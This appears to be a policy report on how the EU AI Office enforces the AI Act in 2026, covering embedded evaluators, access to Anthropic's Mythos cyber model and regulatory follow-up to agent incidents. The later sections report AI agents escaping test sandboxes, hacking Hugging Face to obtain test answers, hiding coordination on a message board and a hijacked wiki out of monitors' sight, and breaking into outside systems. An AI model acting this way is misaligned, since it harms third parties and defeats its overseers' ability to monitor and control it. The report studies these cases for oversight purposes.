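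Zoltán Tanács, Hungary's minister for science and technology, repeated the proposal on 1 December, before a meeting of EU ministers in Brussels. He noted that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had just called for similar measures. But he argued that companies' voluntary promises were not enough and that governments had to take over such initiatives.

Anthropic had already announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential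 information and ask for delays.

Anthropic compared METR's staff to resident bank examiners, whom American regulators have long placed at the largest banks to read internal reports, attend meetings and question managers all year round. METR's staff have similar daily access but lack the examiners' legal backing. Banks must admit examiners by law, and the examiners' agency can order a bank to change its practices. METR has access because Anthropic agreed to it, and it cannot order changes. It can publish its findings, though, while bank examiners' findings are normally confidential.

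Banking also shows the risk of placing supervisors inside companies. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked the finance professor David Beim to review its supervision. His 2009 report found that examiners were too deferential to the banks, and one person interviewed had seen "capture" set in within three weeks. People who share an office with a company's staff come to depend on them for information and start to see problems their way. The European Central Bank tries to limit this by rotating the leaders of its supervisory teams and using separate teams for on-site inspections. FAST would need similar rules, but rotating people would be hard in a field with so few specialists.

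FAST faces bigger legal and political obstacles. Because the AI Act generally exempts models still in development, the EU would need a new law or the companies' consent. Most of the companies are American, and the White House has already shown, with the British institute, that it can interrupt a foreign government's access. A European team could hardly stop a training run in California on its own, although the EU could threaten to keep the finished model off its market.

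Staffing would be difficult too. If FAST sent six people to each of five developers, as many as METR has at Anthropic, it would need 30 specialists, three quarters as many as work in the AI safety unit. The AI Office could start more modestly by reading what METR publishes and, once the model is on the European market, using a request for information to ask Anthropic for the redacted passages. The Office would then get some of the benefit of an inside team without having to employ one.

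Martino Lena considers access necessary but not sufficient, because more experts would still judge a model by its developer's standards. An embedded evaluator can confirm that a company followed its own rule for stopping tests, but someone with public authority must decide whether the rule was good enough. Hungary's plan would at least give embedded staff that authority, which METR lacks.

### Verifying what companies declare

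In their open letter of November 2026, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain asked EU leaders for the means to verify companies' claims about computing power and test results. This would go further than reading companies' reports but stop short of placing staff in their offices. According to Uuk, they also want the Commission to follow its requests for information with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market. They argued that the year's models had brought a "seismic shift in systemic risk" and that full enforcement would also benefit European companies.

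A check on computing power can begin with the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and the number of tokens (fragments of text) in its training data. Training a typical language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token. If a company declares 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens, training would have taken about 6 × 10^24 operations, which is below the AI Act's threshold of 10^25.

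The other estimate is based on the hardware. If the company ran 10,000 chips for 60 days, and each chip performed 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the total is about 2 × 10^25, above the threshold. There may be an innocent explanation, such as failed runs or work on another model, but the company should have to give it. The comparison is useful only if the chip records are reliable, so the Office would want to confirm them with the data centre's owner.

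The Office, or experts working for it, could check a company's test results by repeating a random sample of the tests on the same version of the model. Repeating even a tenth of them would make it risky for the company to exaggerate. But if the company chose tests that were too easy and reported the results correctly, repeating those tests would only confirm the flattering results.

### Choosing between them

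Contractors, other EU bodies and placed staff have different strengths, so the Office does not have to settle on one of them.

| | Contractors | Other EU bodies | Experts placed in companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | About five months from the bidding deadline to the first meeting | Staff are already in place, but have their own priorities | Weeks if a company agrees; probably years if the EU needs a new law |
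| Cost | About €3 million a year for six lots | Mostly within existing budgets | About 30 specialists for five developers |
| Access | Public versions, or what the Commission obtains under Article 92 | Full for open models, limited for closed ones | Unreleased models, internal records and staff |
| Independence | May also want work from developers | No commercial clients, but subject to the Commission | At risk from daily contact with the company |
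| Where knowledge stays | Mostly with the contractor | Inside the EU institutions | With the evaluators, under confidentiality rules |

A contractor is usually the best choice for a test that the Office needs only occasionally. For example, it would make little sense to employ a full-time expert on radiological weapons. The Joint Research Centre is better suited to work that the EU will repeat for years, such as running the same tests on each new open model, because the results and the staff stay within the institutions. Only experts placed in AI companies can see a problem before a model is released, so their access is the most valuable, but the EU has the least control over whether it gets that access.

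Contractors keep much of what they learn. The Office will own the reports and the private tests, but the engineers who know why they rejected an earlier version of a test will move on to other clients. The Office can retain more of this knowledge by having its own staff run some tests alongside the contractor and by requiring the raw data and working code. It should include these conditions in the original contract, since the contractor has little reason to offer them later.

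The Office also needs its own specialists to judge the quality of contractors' work. Suppose a contractor delivers a test with 500 questions about handling viruses, and a model answers 62% correctly, when the agreed threshold for concern is 60%. The margin of error on a test of this length is about four percentage points either way, so the result does not show which side of the threshold the model is on. A specialist would also ask how human virologists score, and whether the questions cover the practical steps where most amateurs fail or only facts from textbooks. An official without this expertise would have to accept the contractor's interpretation, and would tend to choose between bidders at the next tender by their price and reputation.

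Some decisions should not go to a contractor. Deciding how much help a model can give with a weapon before it is too much is partly a matter of what risk the public should bear. This is presumably why the tender has the Office take part in the workshops that set the thresholds. Having two of the Office's specialists follow each of the six lots closely would take 12 people, almost a third of the AI safety unit. They would learn a good deal from the contractors but have less time to read the reports that companies send in.

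## Access to Claude Mythos in spring 2026

In April 2026 the AI Office had contractors, a growing safety unit and a Code of Practice that Anthropic had signed, but it could not yet require a company to give it access to a model. On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at breaking into software that the company did not plan to make it generally available. The British institute published its test results six days later. In September the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, received a Mythos model to test.

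### What Anthropic disclosed

To use a software flaw, an attacker has to find it and then write an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to crash or take control of a machine. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) described a model, Mythos Preview, that did both better than all but the most skilled people. It had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and found nearly all of the published examples without human guidance. One flaw, in an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old. Another was in video software, in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without catching the problem.

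Anthropic had a commercial reason to present Mythos as powerful, but outside tests mostly supported its claims. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* compared about fifteen benchmarks and found a major advance in writing exploits. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that the model solved 73% of expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could solve before April 2025. Mythos was the first model to finish the institute's 32-step simulated attack on a company network, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model. The institute added that its simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result did not show that Mythos could break into a well-defended company.

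Anthropic gave 11 partners early access to Claude Mythos. All 11 are based in the United States, and they include Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received early access. The programme, called Project Glasswing, was meant to let them find and fix flaws before other developers' models matched Mythos's capabilities. Anthropic said it was also in talks with American officials about the model.

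### From April to September

Germany's national cybersecurity agency, the BSI, said it had been in touch with Anthropic a few weeks before the announcement, though it had not tested the model. ENISA declined to say whether it had been in contact with the company. The AI Office had held regular talks with Anthropic since August 2025, according to ICTbusiness' *EU Pushes for Access to Anthropic's Mythos*, but it is not public whether Mythos came up before April.

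On 17 April the Commission confirmed that it had "received certain information" from Anthropic, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Briefs EU Regulators on Mythos Cybersecurity Concerns*. By then the British results had been public for four days. On 4 May Commissioner Valdis Dombrovskis said that Anthropic had briefed Commission representatives on the model's abilities and risks. Denuit's *European Commission is in contact with American artificial intelligence company Anthropic* reports that the two sides had also discussed letting European companies, particularly banks, use the model to test their defences.

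Two days later the head of the AI Office, Lucilla Sioli, told a committee of the European Parliament that the talks had not led to access. LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that she said the Office's own analysis had found "significant capabilities" and that other models would soon have them too. This was correct, but Anthropic had published much the same conclusion a month earlier. Anthropic declined to attend the meeting, citing short notice. According to Agence Europe's *MEPs warn that EU rules are inadequate to deal with AI models*, Hans de Vries of ENISA expected difficult times with more attacks, but did not think the lack of access was a disaster, because companies were already using weaker models to fix flaws.

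OpenAI then offered the Commission access to its own latest model. On 11 May, five weeks after the Mythos announcement, the Commission welcomed the offer and said it would like the same from Anthropic. Its spokesperson could not yet say whether ENISA, the AI Office or the wider digital department would get access, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission has welcomed OpenAI's intention to give it access to GPT-5.5* (2026).

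Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026) reported that Commission officials were due to visit Anthropic in San Francisco on 28 May. That weekend, Anthropic told the Commission that ENISA could join Glasswing, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). ENISA was one of many new partners. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that the project would expand to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries.

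ENISA could not start using the model until the EU had set up a secure way to do so, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*. The two sides were also negotiating how much access Anthropic would have to EU systems, heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos* reported, citing the Financial Times. Anthropic did not want the model to leak, and an agency that collects information on Europe's weak points would not want to expose its systems to a foreign company.

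In June Anthropic released Mythos 5 to selected partners and Fable 5, a similar model with added safeguards, to the public. By mid-June the US government had barred foreign governments, companies and individuals from both, according to Newman's *EU calls for cooperation on frontier AI after US blocks Anthropic models* (2026). The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* explains that Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because it could not reliably tell users' nationalities. The trigger appears to have been a way of getting past Fable 5's safeguards, though IAPP's *The Anthropic episode* notes that the two sides disagree about what led to the order.

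On 30 June Anthropic restored Mythos 5 for a small group of approved American agencies and Glasswing participants. ENISA was not using it. The Commission confirmed the next day that the offer "has not yet concretely materialized in effective access", MLex (2026) reported. By the time Anthropic appeared before the Parliament on 14 July, the US government had dropped its restrictions on foreign users, according to IAPP's *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty*.

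The Commission announced on 10 September that ENISA had access to Mythos 5. The agency already had two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6-Cyber and GPT-6 Astra (Newman, 2026, *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*). It did not get the newer Mythos 5.1 (Techzine, *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*). No one has said which safeguards were active in ENISA's version (The Next Web, *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*). If the model refuses many hacking requests, ENISA could easily underestimate its capabilities.

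There was no public sign of findings by early December. On 6 October Anthropic let any security professional apply for access to its most capable models, including Mythos 5.1, so ENISA was only about a month ahead of an ordinary security company.

By mid-May, the British institute had tested a second version of Mythos Preview, which finished the 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). With only ten attempts each, the rise from three successes to six could be luck. But the new version also completed a second simulation that no earlier model had completed. In February the institute had estimated that AI's hacking abilities were doubling every 4.7 months, and The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that Mythos exceeded that trend. ENISA got access a little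 over five months after the first announcement, so AI's hacking abilities had probably more than doubled in that time.

The EU lost less knowledge by waiting than this suggests, since anyone in Brussels could read the British results, though these did not cover European networks in particular. The bigger loss was in defence. Glasswing's first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by early June. Europeans benefit when Microsoft or Apple fixes its products, but European organisations outside the programme could not use the model to check their own software.

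### Müller's question and Virkkunen's answer

The Polish MEP Piotr Müller, from the conservative ECR group, asked the Commission how many officials worked on advanced models and whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules on them. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen replied after Anthropic's offer to ENISA but before the August powers began. She gave the number of staff, said the safety unit's staff were mostly technical and strong in cybersecurity, and cited help from ENISA. Pisonero Hernández reported that from August, requests for information and, where necessary, access to models would "become mandatory".

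The answer was reassuring about the staff, whose skills suited a model like Mythos. But Müller had asked about capacity, and the number of people with the right background does not show that they can test a frontier model quickly. Quick testing also requires prepared tests, a secure place to run them and practice on earlier models. The British institute had been building such tests since 2023.

ENISA's help is also limited because the agency advises EU institutions and governments on cybersecurity and does not supervise AI companies. Anthropic offered it the model through a programme for protecting software, not for checking whether a developer has met its legal duties. ENISA's findings could still help the AI Office, but the Office would have to make sure that ENISA ran the tests the Office needed.

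### Why it took five months

The delay between Anthropic's announcement and ENISA's access falls into four periods with different causes.

| Period in 2026 | Length | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April to 30 May | 53 days | Anthropic had not offered access |
| 30 May to mid-June | About two weeks | No agreement yet on secure access |
| Mid-June to 1 July | About two weeks | The American order |
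| 1 July to 10 September | 71 days | Further talks, at first with American restrictions still in place |

A shortage of experts explains little of this directly, because even a much larger safety unit would have had no model to test. LaCasse, citing an April Politico report, notes that officials in the AI Office considered it understaffed and too low in the Commission's hierarchy to respond to a major crisis, but the first obstacle in this case was getting the model.

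Expertise may have mattered indirectly, by making a public body worth working with. The British institute got the model even though it also had no legal power over Anthropic. A developer benefits when a skilled team finds a weakness before launch, and Anthropic later brought in the institute to test Fable 5's safeguards. Farrell (2026), in *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos*, attributes Britain's speed to the institute's unusual pay and hiring rules and its closeness to political leaders. But expertise was not always enough. Germany's BSI, a large technical agency with early contacts at Anthropic, had not tested the model by mid-April.

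If the EU had had a secure testing environment ready when the offer came, ENISA might have gained access to Mythos Preview before the American order in June. It might then have kept that access, because the order covered only Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic's other models kept running.

The lack of legal power is a better explanation, since until 2 August the Commission could only ask for access. Access came less than six weeks after that date, which suggests the law helped. However, the Commission described a "constructive collaboration" with Anthropic and has not said whether it threatened to use its new powers. OpenAI was also under the same law, but it offered access in May and gave ENISA GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release. The comparison is a little unfair to Anthropic, because Astra was on general sale and ENISA already had an arrangement with OpenAI, but OpenAI still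 volunteered access while Anthropic withheld it for months.

The evidence for April and May therefore points mainly to Anthropic's choice of partners. The company had a defensible reason to be selective, since each additional user of a powerful hacking tool adds to the risk that someone will steal or misuse it. But Anthropic was probably not entirely free to choose. The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* reported White House concerns about sharing Mythos more widely even before the June order. For several weeks after that order, the US government rather than Anthropic decided whether a European agency could use the model.

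### If the August powers had applied in April

The AI Act's duties apply to models that a company places on the EU market. According to The Decoder, Laura Caroli, who helped draft the Act, said the EU was sidelined because Anthropic had not released Mythos there. The think tank CEPS (2026) considers the existing law mostly sufficient and points out that it covers foreign developers once they place a model on the EU market.

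It is unclear whether Mythos Preview was on the EU market, because EU law does not require a general release. A company can place a model on the market by first supplying it for use in the EU as part of its business, even for free. Anthropic planned to charge Glasswing participants once their free credits ran out, so if any of them used the model in the EU, the Commission could have argued that the Act already applied.

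Farrell goes further and argues that the Act covers a model from the start of training if its developer plans to sell it in the EU. He relies on a passage in the preamble about risks "along the entire lifecycle of the model". But Anthropic could have resisted a demand for access by citing the Act's exception for models still in development, at least until it had European customers for Mythos.

The Commission was in a stronger position to get information from Anthropic than to get access to the model. Its spokesperson said in April that the Code obliged Anthropic to assess risks from a service that "may or may not be offered in Europe" (Mobile World Live, *Anthropic talks AI models with European Commission*, 2026). Anthropic also sold other Claude models in the EU, so the Office could have asked how the company was applying its safety framework and set a deadline for the answer. The Office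 might then have learned in a week or two what the Commission learned from meetings by early May.

Compulsory access would have taken longer, because the Office must first consult the AI Board and Anthropic could have disputed that the Act applied. The American order would then have forced Anthropic to choose between breaking American export rules and risking a European fine, and it would almost certainly have followed the order. The Commission's most severe measure, taking a model off the EU market, would not have threatened Anthropic because it was not selling the model there.

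Farrell would require developers to get approval before they sell a model with systemic risk in the EU, as drug makers already must for medicines. The AI Office would see the evidence before European customers got the model. But a developer could still build a model like Mythos, share it only with partners in the United States and never apply for approval.

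## The first enforcement requests and the agent incidents of 2026

The European Commission's powers over model providers took effect on 2 August 2026, twelve days after OpenAI admitted that its AI agents had broken into another company's systems. Anthropic had disclosed similar break-ins on 30 July. The Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists cyberattacks and loss of control among the risks that the most advanced providers must address, so the incidents were clearly relevant to the AI Office's work. It is much less clear that the law covered them, because both companies were running tests at the time.

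### What happened in July

On 16 July Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. The company had contained the attack and told the police, but did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

OpenAI identified itself on 21 July. It had been testing how well its models could attack software, in a closed environment without internet access, and had switched off the filters that block risky requests in its public products. Some agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and others on a more powerful model that OpenAI had not released. According to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), the agents escaped the environment and hacked Hugging Face to get the answers to the test, apparently without anyone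 instructing them to. METR's independent investigation, published in August, found that about 700 agents had joined the attack. METR thought their main motive was to learn how OpenAI scored the test, rather than to steal the answers.

OpenAI had some warning before the break-in at Hugging Face. The agents had been sharing their discoveries on an improvised message board, which the company's monitoring missed for about two months. Küsters reports in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, an analysis for the think tank cep, that staff found the board because of an unrelated outage and removed it, but a model that was still running rebuilt it within two days, before the break-in.

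Anthropic's case had a simpler cause, a configuration mistake that connected its Claude models to the internet during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but they entered the systems of three outside organisations, and the company later disclosed a fourth case. In its own September assessment, Anthropic judged that the models had recklessly discounted evidence that the systems were real. A supervisor would want to ask the two companies different questions, because OpenAI's agents broke through a barrier and Anthropic had failed to put one up.

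### From briefings to formal requests

An official said on 31 July that both companies had informed the Commission before the incidents became public, Foo reports in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The official left open whether the Commission would follow up formally. The AI Office therefore learned of these incidents early only because the companies chose to inform the Commission.

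The first formal requests went out on 24 August, 22 days after the enforcement powers began. Mätzler, whose law firm represents AI providers in the EU, reports that they were titled "Simple request for information". In EU competition cases, a company that ignores a simple request cannot be fined until the Commission follows up with a binding one. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* describes a similar sequence for the AI requests, in which a company risks a fine for not responding only after a second request.

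*AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen told Euractiv that these companies had to explain how they comply with copyright rules, so the number that had to answer questions about safety may be smaller. Many of the companies had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions.

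Only some developers of the "most advanced" models received the safety questions, and Virkkunen did not name them. The Commission asked how they stop people, or an AI, from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Virkkunen said the Commission had not written to every provider because it had already been in close dialogue with some. Relying on dialogue saves work for a small team, but a misleading answer does not carry the same penalties as it would in response to a formal request.

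On 9 October, Commissioner Virkkunen told the scientific panel that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. One question was whether their models run in environments the systems cannot break out of, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). In Dublin on 14 October, Virkkunen said the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), published the same day, identified OpenAI and Anthropic as companies under investigation. The Office had written to them after finding the documents they supplied voluntarily insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the Euronews report, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

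The October statements probably referred to the August requests rather than a new round, since the three subjects are the same. If OpenAI and Anthropic were among the August recipients, the Office had read their voluntary documents, found them inadequate and written to both companies within five weeks of OpenAI's admission, which is quick for the Commission in August.

The second set of questions, to which the scientific panel had contributed, became public in November. Uuk reports that it covered the number of incidents, effects in the EU, changes in safety practices, and models that are harder to monitor.

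The table counts the days from each company's public disclosure, because the exact dates of the break-ins are mostly unknown.

| EU step in 2026 | Days after OpenAI's admission (21 July) | Days after Anthropic's disclosure (30 July) |
|---|---|---|
| 31 July: Commission confirms talks with both companies | 10 | 1 |
| 2 August: enforcement powers begin | 12 | 3 |
| 24 August: first formal requests | 34 | 25 |
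| 9 October: special meeting of the scientific panel | 80 | 71 |
| 14 October: Virkkunen's statement in Dublin | 85 | 76 |
| By 24 November: further questions | up to 126 | up to 117 |

METR published its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in on 26 August, two days after the AI Office sent its first formal questions. METR had OpenAI's cooperation and only one case to study, while the Office was writing to companies on three continents in terms that might have to stand up in court. The US Federal Trade Commission, as another public authority, is a fairer comparison. Bot Mutiny, citing Axios, notes that the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic its demands for documents about safety incidents on 14 October. That was 51 days after the AI Office's first requests.

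The Office's delay between August and November is harder to defend. It asked for a full count of incidents about three months after its first requests, though it may have asked informally earlier. By November, OpenAI had moved on from GPT-5.6 Sol and was selling GPT-6 Astra.

No public sign had emerged by early December that the Commission had opened a model evaluation, found a breach or proposed a fine. The Commission said on 25 November that the Office had briefed the panel on its "first enforcement actions", but it described only the requests. Mätzler, writing a week later, also discusses only requests. The companies may well have answered, but their replies are confidential.

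The Commission also has political reasons to move carefully. After it fined Google $1 billion in July under a different law, President Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs, according to The Next Web.

### The incidents OpenAI did not volunteer

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the AI Office. What it did about two other incidents is less reassuring.

Outside researchers discovered that OpenAI agents had taken over a dormant German-language wiki for two months and used it to pass messages to one another in roughly 18,000 posts. OpenAI confirmed this on 5 September. Two days later, The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reported that Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier had confirmed the filing but would not say when it was made. Yet Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* stated on 18 September that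 OpenAI had not reported the wiki incident. Both accounts seem to rest on the same remarks, in which the Commission warned that incident reports are "not just a tick-box", so one outlet probably misunderstood them, though it is unclear which.

The other incident involved RubyGems, an online software registry. On 11 September, independent researchers revealed that OpenAI agents had targeted it in May and had tried, among other things, to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the site for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the attempted exploit. A week later, the Commission knew about the case and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal report.

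OpenAI did not necessarily break the law. Article 55 requires providers to report "serious incidents" without undue delay, but the law does not specify how serious an incident has to be. The Code of Practice sets a reporting deadline of five days for cybersecurity breaches and 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Nobody has shown that the wiki takeover caused measurable harm, so it is unclear which deadline applied, if any. Euractiv suspects that OpenAI interprets the duty rather narrowly.

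American law is no stricter. California, New York and Illinois define a reportable incident the same way, and three of their four categories require actual harm. The fourth covers a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena conclude that OpenAI arguably had no duty under these laws to report even the Hugging Face break-in. They object that such conditions are backwards, since an authority often needs the report to find out whether the incident was serious.

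The larger weakness for the AI Office is that a company can report only what it notices, and only outsiders revealed the wiki and RubyGems cases. The Next Web reports that OpenAI's leadership had known about the wiki for weeks before saying anything publicly. Employees who know of such a delay can alert the Commission through its confidential whistleblower tool. Fortune (2026) reports that the Commission can also interview a company's staff during an investigation.

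In September OpenAI disclosed further cases of misbehaving models and announced an internal framework for reporting such incidents faster. If the company follows it, the Office will learn more. But OpenAI wrote the framework itself, and a regulator might choose a different threshold for reporting.

### Whether the Act covers a model still in testing

Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry and a member of Ireland's AI Advisory Council, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to testing, and that its drafters had never envisaged agents escaping from a test. A company puts an AI system into service when it supplies the system for use, and Scannell thought it "a bit of a stretch" to describe an escape as putting a system into service.

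Küsters reaches a similar conclusion from the reporting duty in Article 55(1)(c), which applies to providers whose models are on the market. Providers therefore have no clear channel for reporting to the AI Office about an unreleased model in an internal test. Küsters calls this gap structural because companies run their most demanding tests before release.

The Commission accepts the exemption but reads it more narrowly. An unnamed official told Euronews, "We won't enforce in the testing phase", but considers the Act enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Hugging Face has customers in the EU. The Commission compares the incident to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

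The comparison gives a reason to regulate such tests, but it is weaker as an interpretation of the AI Act. A virus is dangerous whether or not anyone sells it, so governments have safety rules for laboratories and do not rely on the law on medicines. The Act works more like product law. Most of its duties apply to supplying a model or system as part of a business, and nobody supplied these agents to Hugging Face.

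The exemption in Article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI's test did reach the real world, but the Act defines real-world testing as trying out an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and an accident is difficult to fit into that definition.

The Commission also told MLex (2026) that a company's internal use of a model, including the kind of testing OpenAI and Anthropic did, might count as placing the model on the market. The Act's preamble gives this some support, because it exempts purely internal uses only if they are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. If the agents had reached Europeans' personal data, the exemption would be harder to claim. The November question about effects in the EU would then matter legally. However, a preamble can help interpret Article 2(8) but cannot override it.

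The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, pointed out that GPT-5.6 Sol was already available in Europe. The Commission's best argument may be that OpenAI therefore already had duties for at least one of the models involved. Article 55 also requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that stem from a model's development, not only from its sale or use.

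OpenAI could reply that the unreleased model was mainly responsible, and that customers never received Sol without its filters. The Commission's 2025 guidelines weaken the point about filters, because they treat everything a provider develops from the same large training run as a single model. The point about the unreleased model is stronger, because the argument based on Sol would not apply if OpenAI had run the test with the unreleased model alone.

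*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) concludes that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. That seems about right. Whether an incident is reportable is a separate question for each Claude model in Anthropic's tests, so the Commission could have a strong case on one break-in and a weak one on another.

Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute and Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green MEP who helped negotiate the Act, both want it to cover escapes but disagree on how much clarification it needs. Uuk argues that the Act cannot be read as creating a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent starts operating in the real world. Lagodinsky told MLex that the Commission should explain its interpretation as soon as possible. He said the Act would need updating if the exemption turned out to cover escapes. The Commission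 plans to assess each incident separately, which he thinks would not provide enough legal certainty.

The Office can still ask questions despite the dispute. OpenAI and Anthropic sell models in the EU, so the Office can check whether they protect those models properly. They could object to questions that concern only unreleased models, but that would be risky. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that refusing a request or giving misleading answers is "finable on its own". A cautious company will probably answer and save its legal objections for later. The dispute will matter much more if the Commission wants to order a company to change its testing or fine it for an escape.

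### What specialists can and cannot settle

The meaning of "placed on the market" is a question for the Commission's lawyers and, if a company challenges a decision, for the Court of Justice. A larger AI safety unit could not settle it, because understanding every technical step of the Hugging Face break-in would not establish whether Article 2(8) exempts the incident.

Specialists could, however, establish the facts on which some of these legal arguments depend. For example, they could use the logs to work out how much GPT-5.6 Sol contributed and whether it came from the same training run as the unreleased model. They could also check whether the agents touched servers or personal data in the EU. Without that work, the Commission would have to rely on the company's account of what happened. But the findings would help little if the Court decided that the Act does not apply to escapes.

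Closing the gap mainly requires rule-making. Küsters suggests using the Code of Practice, guidance on Article 55 or a separate mechanism to explain how companies should report serious incidents during testing. Guidance is the fastest of these, but it cannot go beyond what the Act allows. Amending Article 2(8) would be safer in court but slower, since even the urgent Digital Omnibus took about eight months.

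Küsters also points to aviation, where independent accident investigators cover test flights as well as commercial ones. This is in some ways a better model than the virus, because the investigators' remit does not depend on whether anyone has sold the aircraft. The AI Office would need a clearer mandate to do the same. In this case it would also need more specialists, because investigators have to reconstruct what happened from records, often while the company is still changing its systems.

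Deciding case by case in the meantime has some merit. The Commission has seen only a few escapes, and a general rule based on them might fit the next one badly. But without a rule, companies have only days after an incident to decide whether they must report it. Those that want to avoid trouble will report too much, while a company that wants to avoid attention has a respectable legal argument for not reporting at all.

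### Too slow, or well prepared?

Axel Voss, the member of the European Parliament who had called for more than 200 enforcement staff, criticised the Commission again in the autumn of 2026, this time arguing that its working methods do not suit a technology that changes so fast. The New York Times reported in September that limited staff and money were holding back enforcement. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* summarised both.

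A bigger budget would help if the Office has too few people, but if its methods are too slow, new staff would face the same procedures and approvals. The dates above fit Voss's explanation somewhat better for the first month, when the Office gathered voluntary documents before it used its new powers. They fit the staffing explanation better for the autumn, when the same small unit had to read answers, follow new incidents and start up a scientific panel. Outsiders cannot confidently separate the two explanations because they see only when the Commission made a step public.

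The Commission argues that the law is strong enough. According to AFP's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (2026), the EU says the Act forces companies to assess and reduce risks under threat of massive fines or even bans. In Dublin, Virkkunen said the Commission was ready to take "all necessary steps" to make companies comply. On 31 July, an official had argued that the incidents showed why developers need proper monitoring, which the Act requires.

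Most of this concerns the Commission's formal powers, whereas Voss and The New York Times were writing about how it uses them. Still, some critics understate those powers. The Commission can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but Scannell told MLex that the Office cannot restrict models on the European market and that fines are the height of its power. Scannell has a stronger case in doubting how much a withdrawal would achieve while the model remains available on the internet. It would achieve even less against a model that has never been on sale.

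According to Uuk, Virkkunen said in November that incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in are often international and likely to recur, and that Brussels was raising the issue in the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. Some cooperation is possible without a new treaty. Arnold and Llerena note that Article 78(5) of the Act allows the Commission to exchange confidential information with non-EU countries once they have a confidentiality agreement.

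Mätzler gives the most favourable verdict on the Office's work, writing that it "has done its homework". Mätzler found the requests less simple than their title suggested, and reports that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions on their duties under Article 55. Before August, Mätzler's firm had found the supervision very cooperative. This is one lawyer's opinion, and a firm that helps providers comply has a reason to tell them that the regulator is serious. But unlike most of the Office's critics, Mätzler represents companies that had to deal with the requests.

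The questions are the best public evidence of the Office's technical skill. In July, before the Office had any formal powers, Arnold and Llerena published a list of what an authority would need to know about the Hugging Face break-in. The list included how hard the test environment was to escape, what instructions and incentives the agents had received, how long OpenAI took to detect and stop the attack, whether it had seen similar incidents before, and when it planned to restart testing.

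The Commission says it has asked about earlier incidents, the security of test environments and the changes each company has made. It has not mentioned asking for the agents' instructions or the full records of what they did. Without these, it is difficult to tell whether a model was unusually reckless or the test rewarded recklessness, and the two problems need different remedies. The Commission has published only brief summaries, so the Office may have asked for both the instructions and the records.
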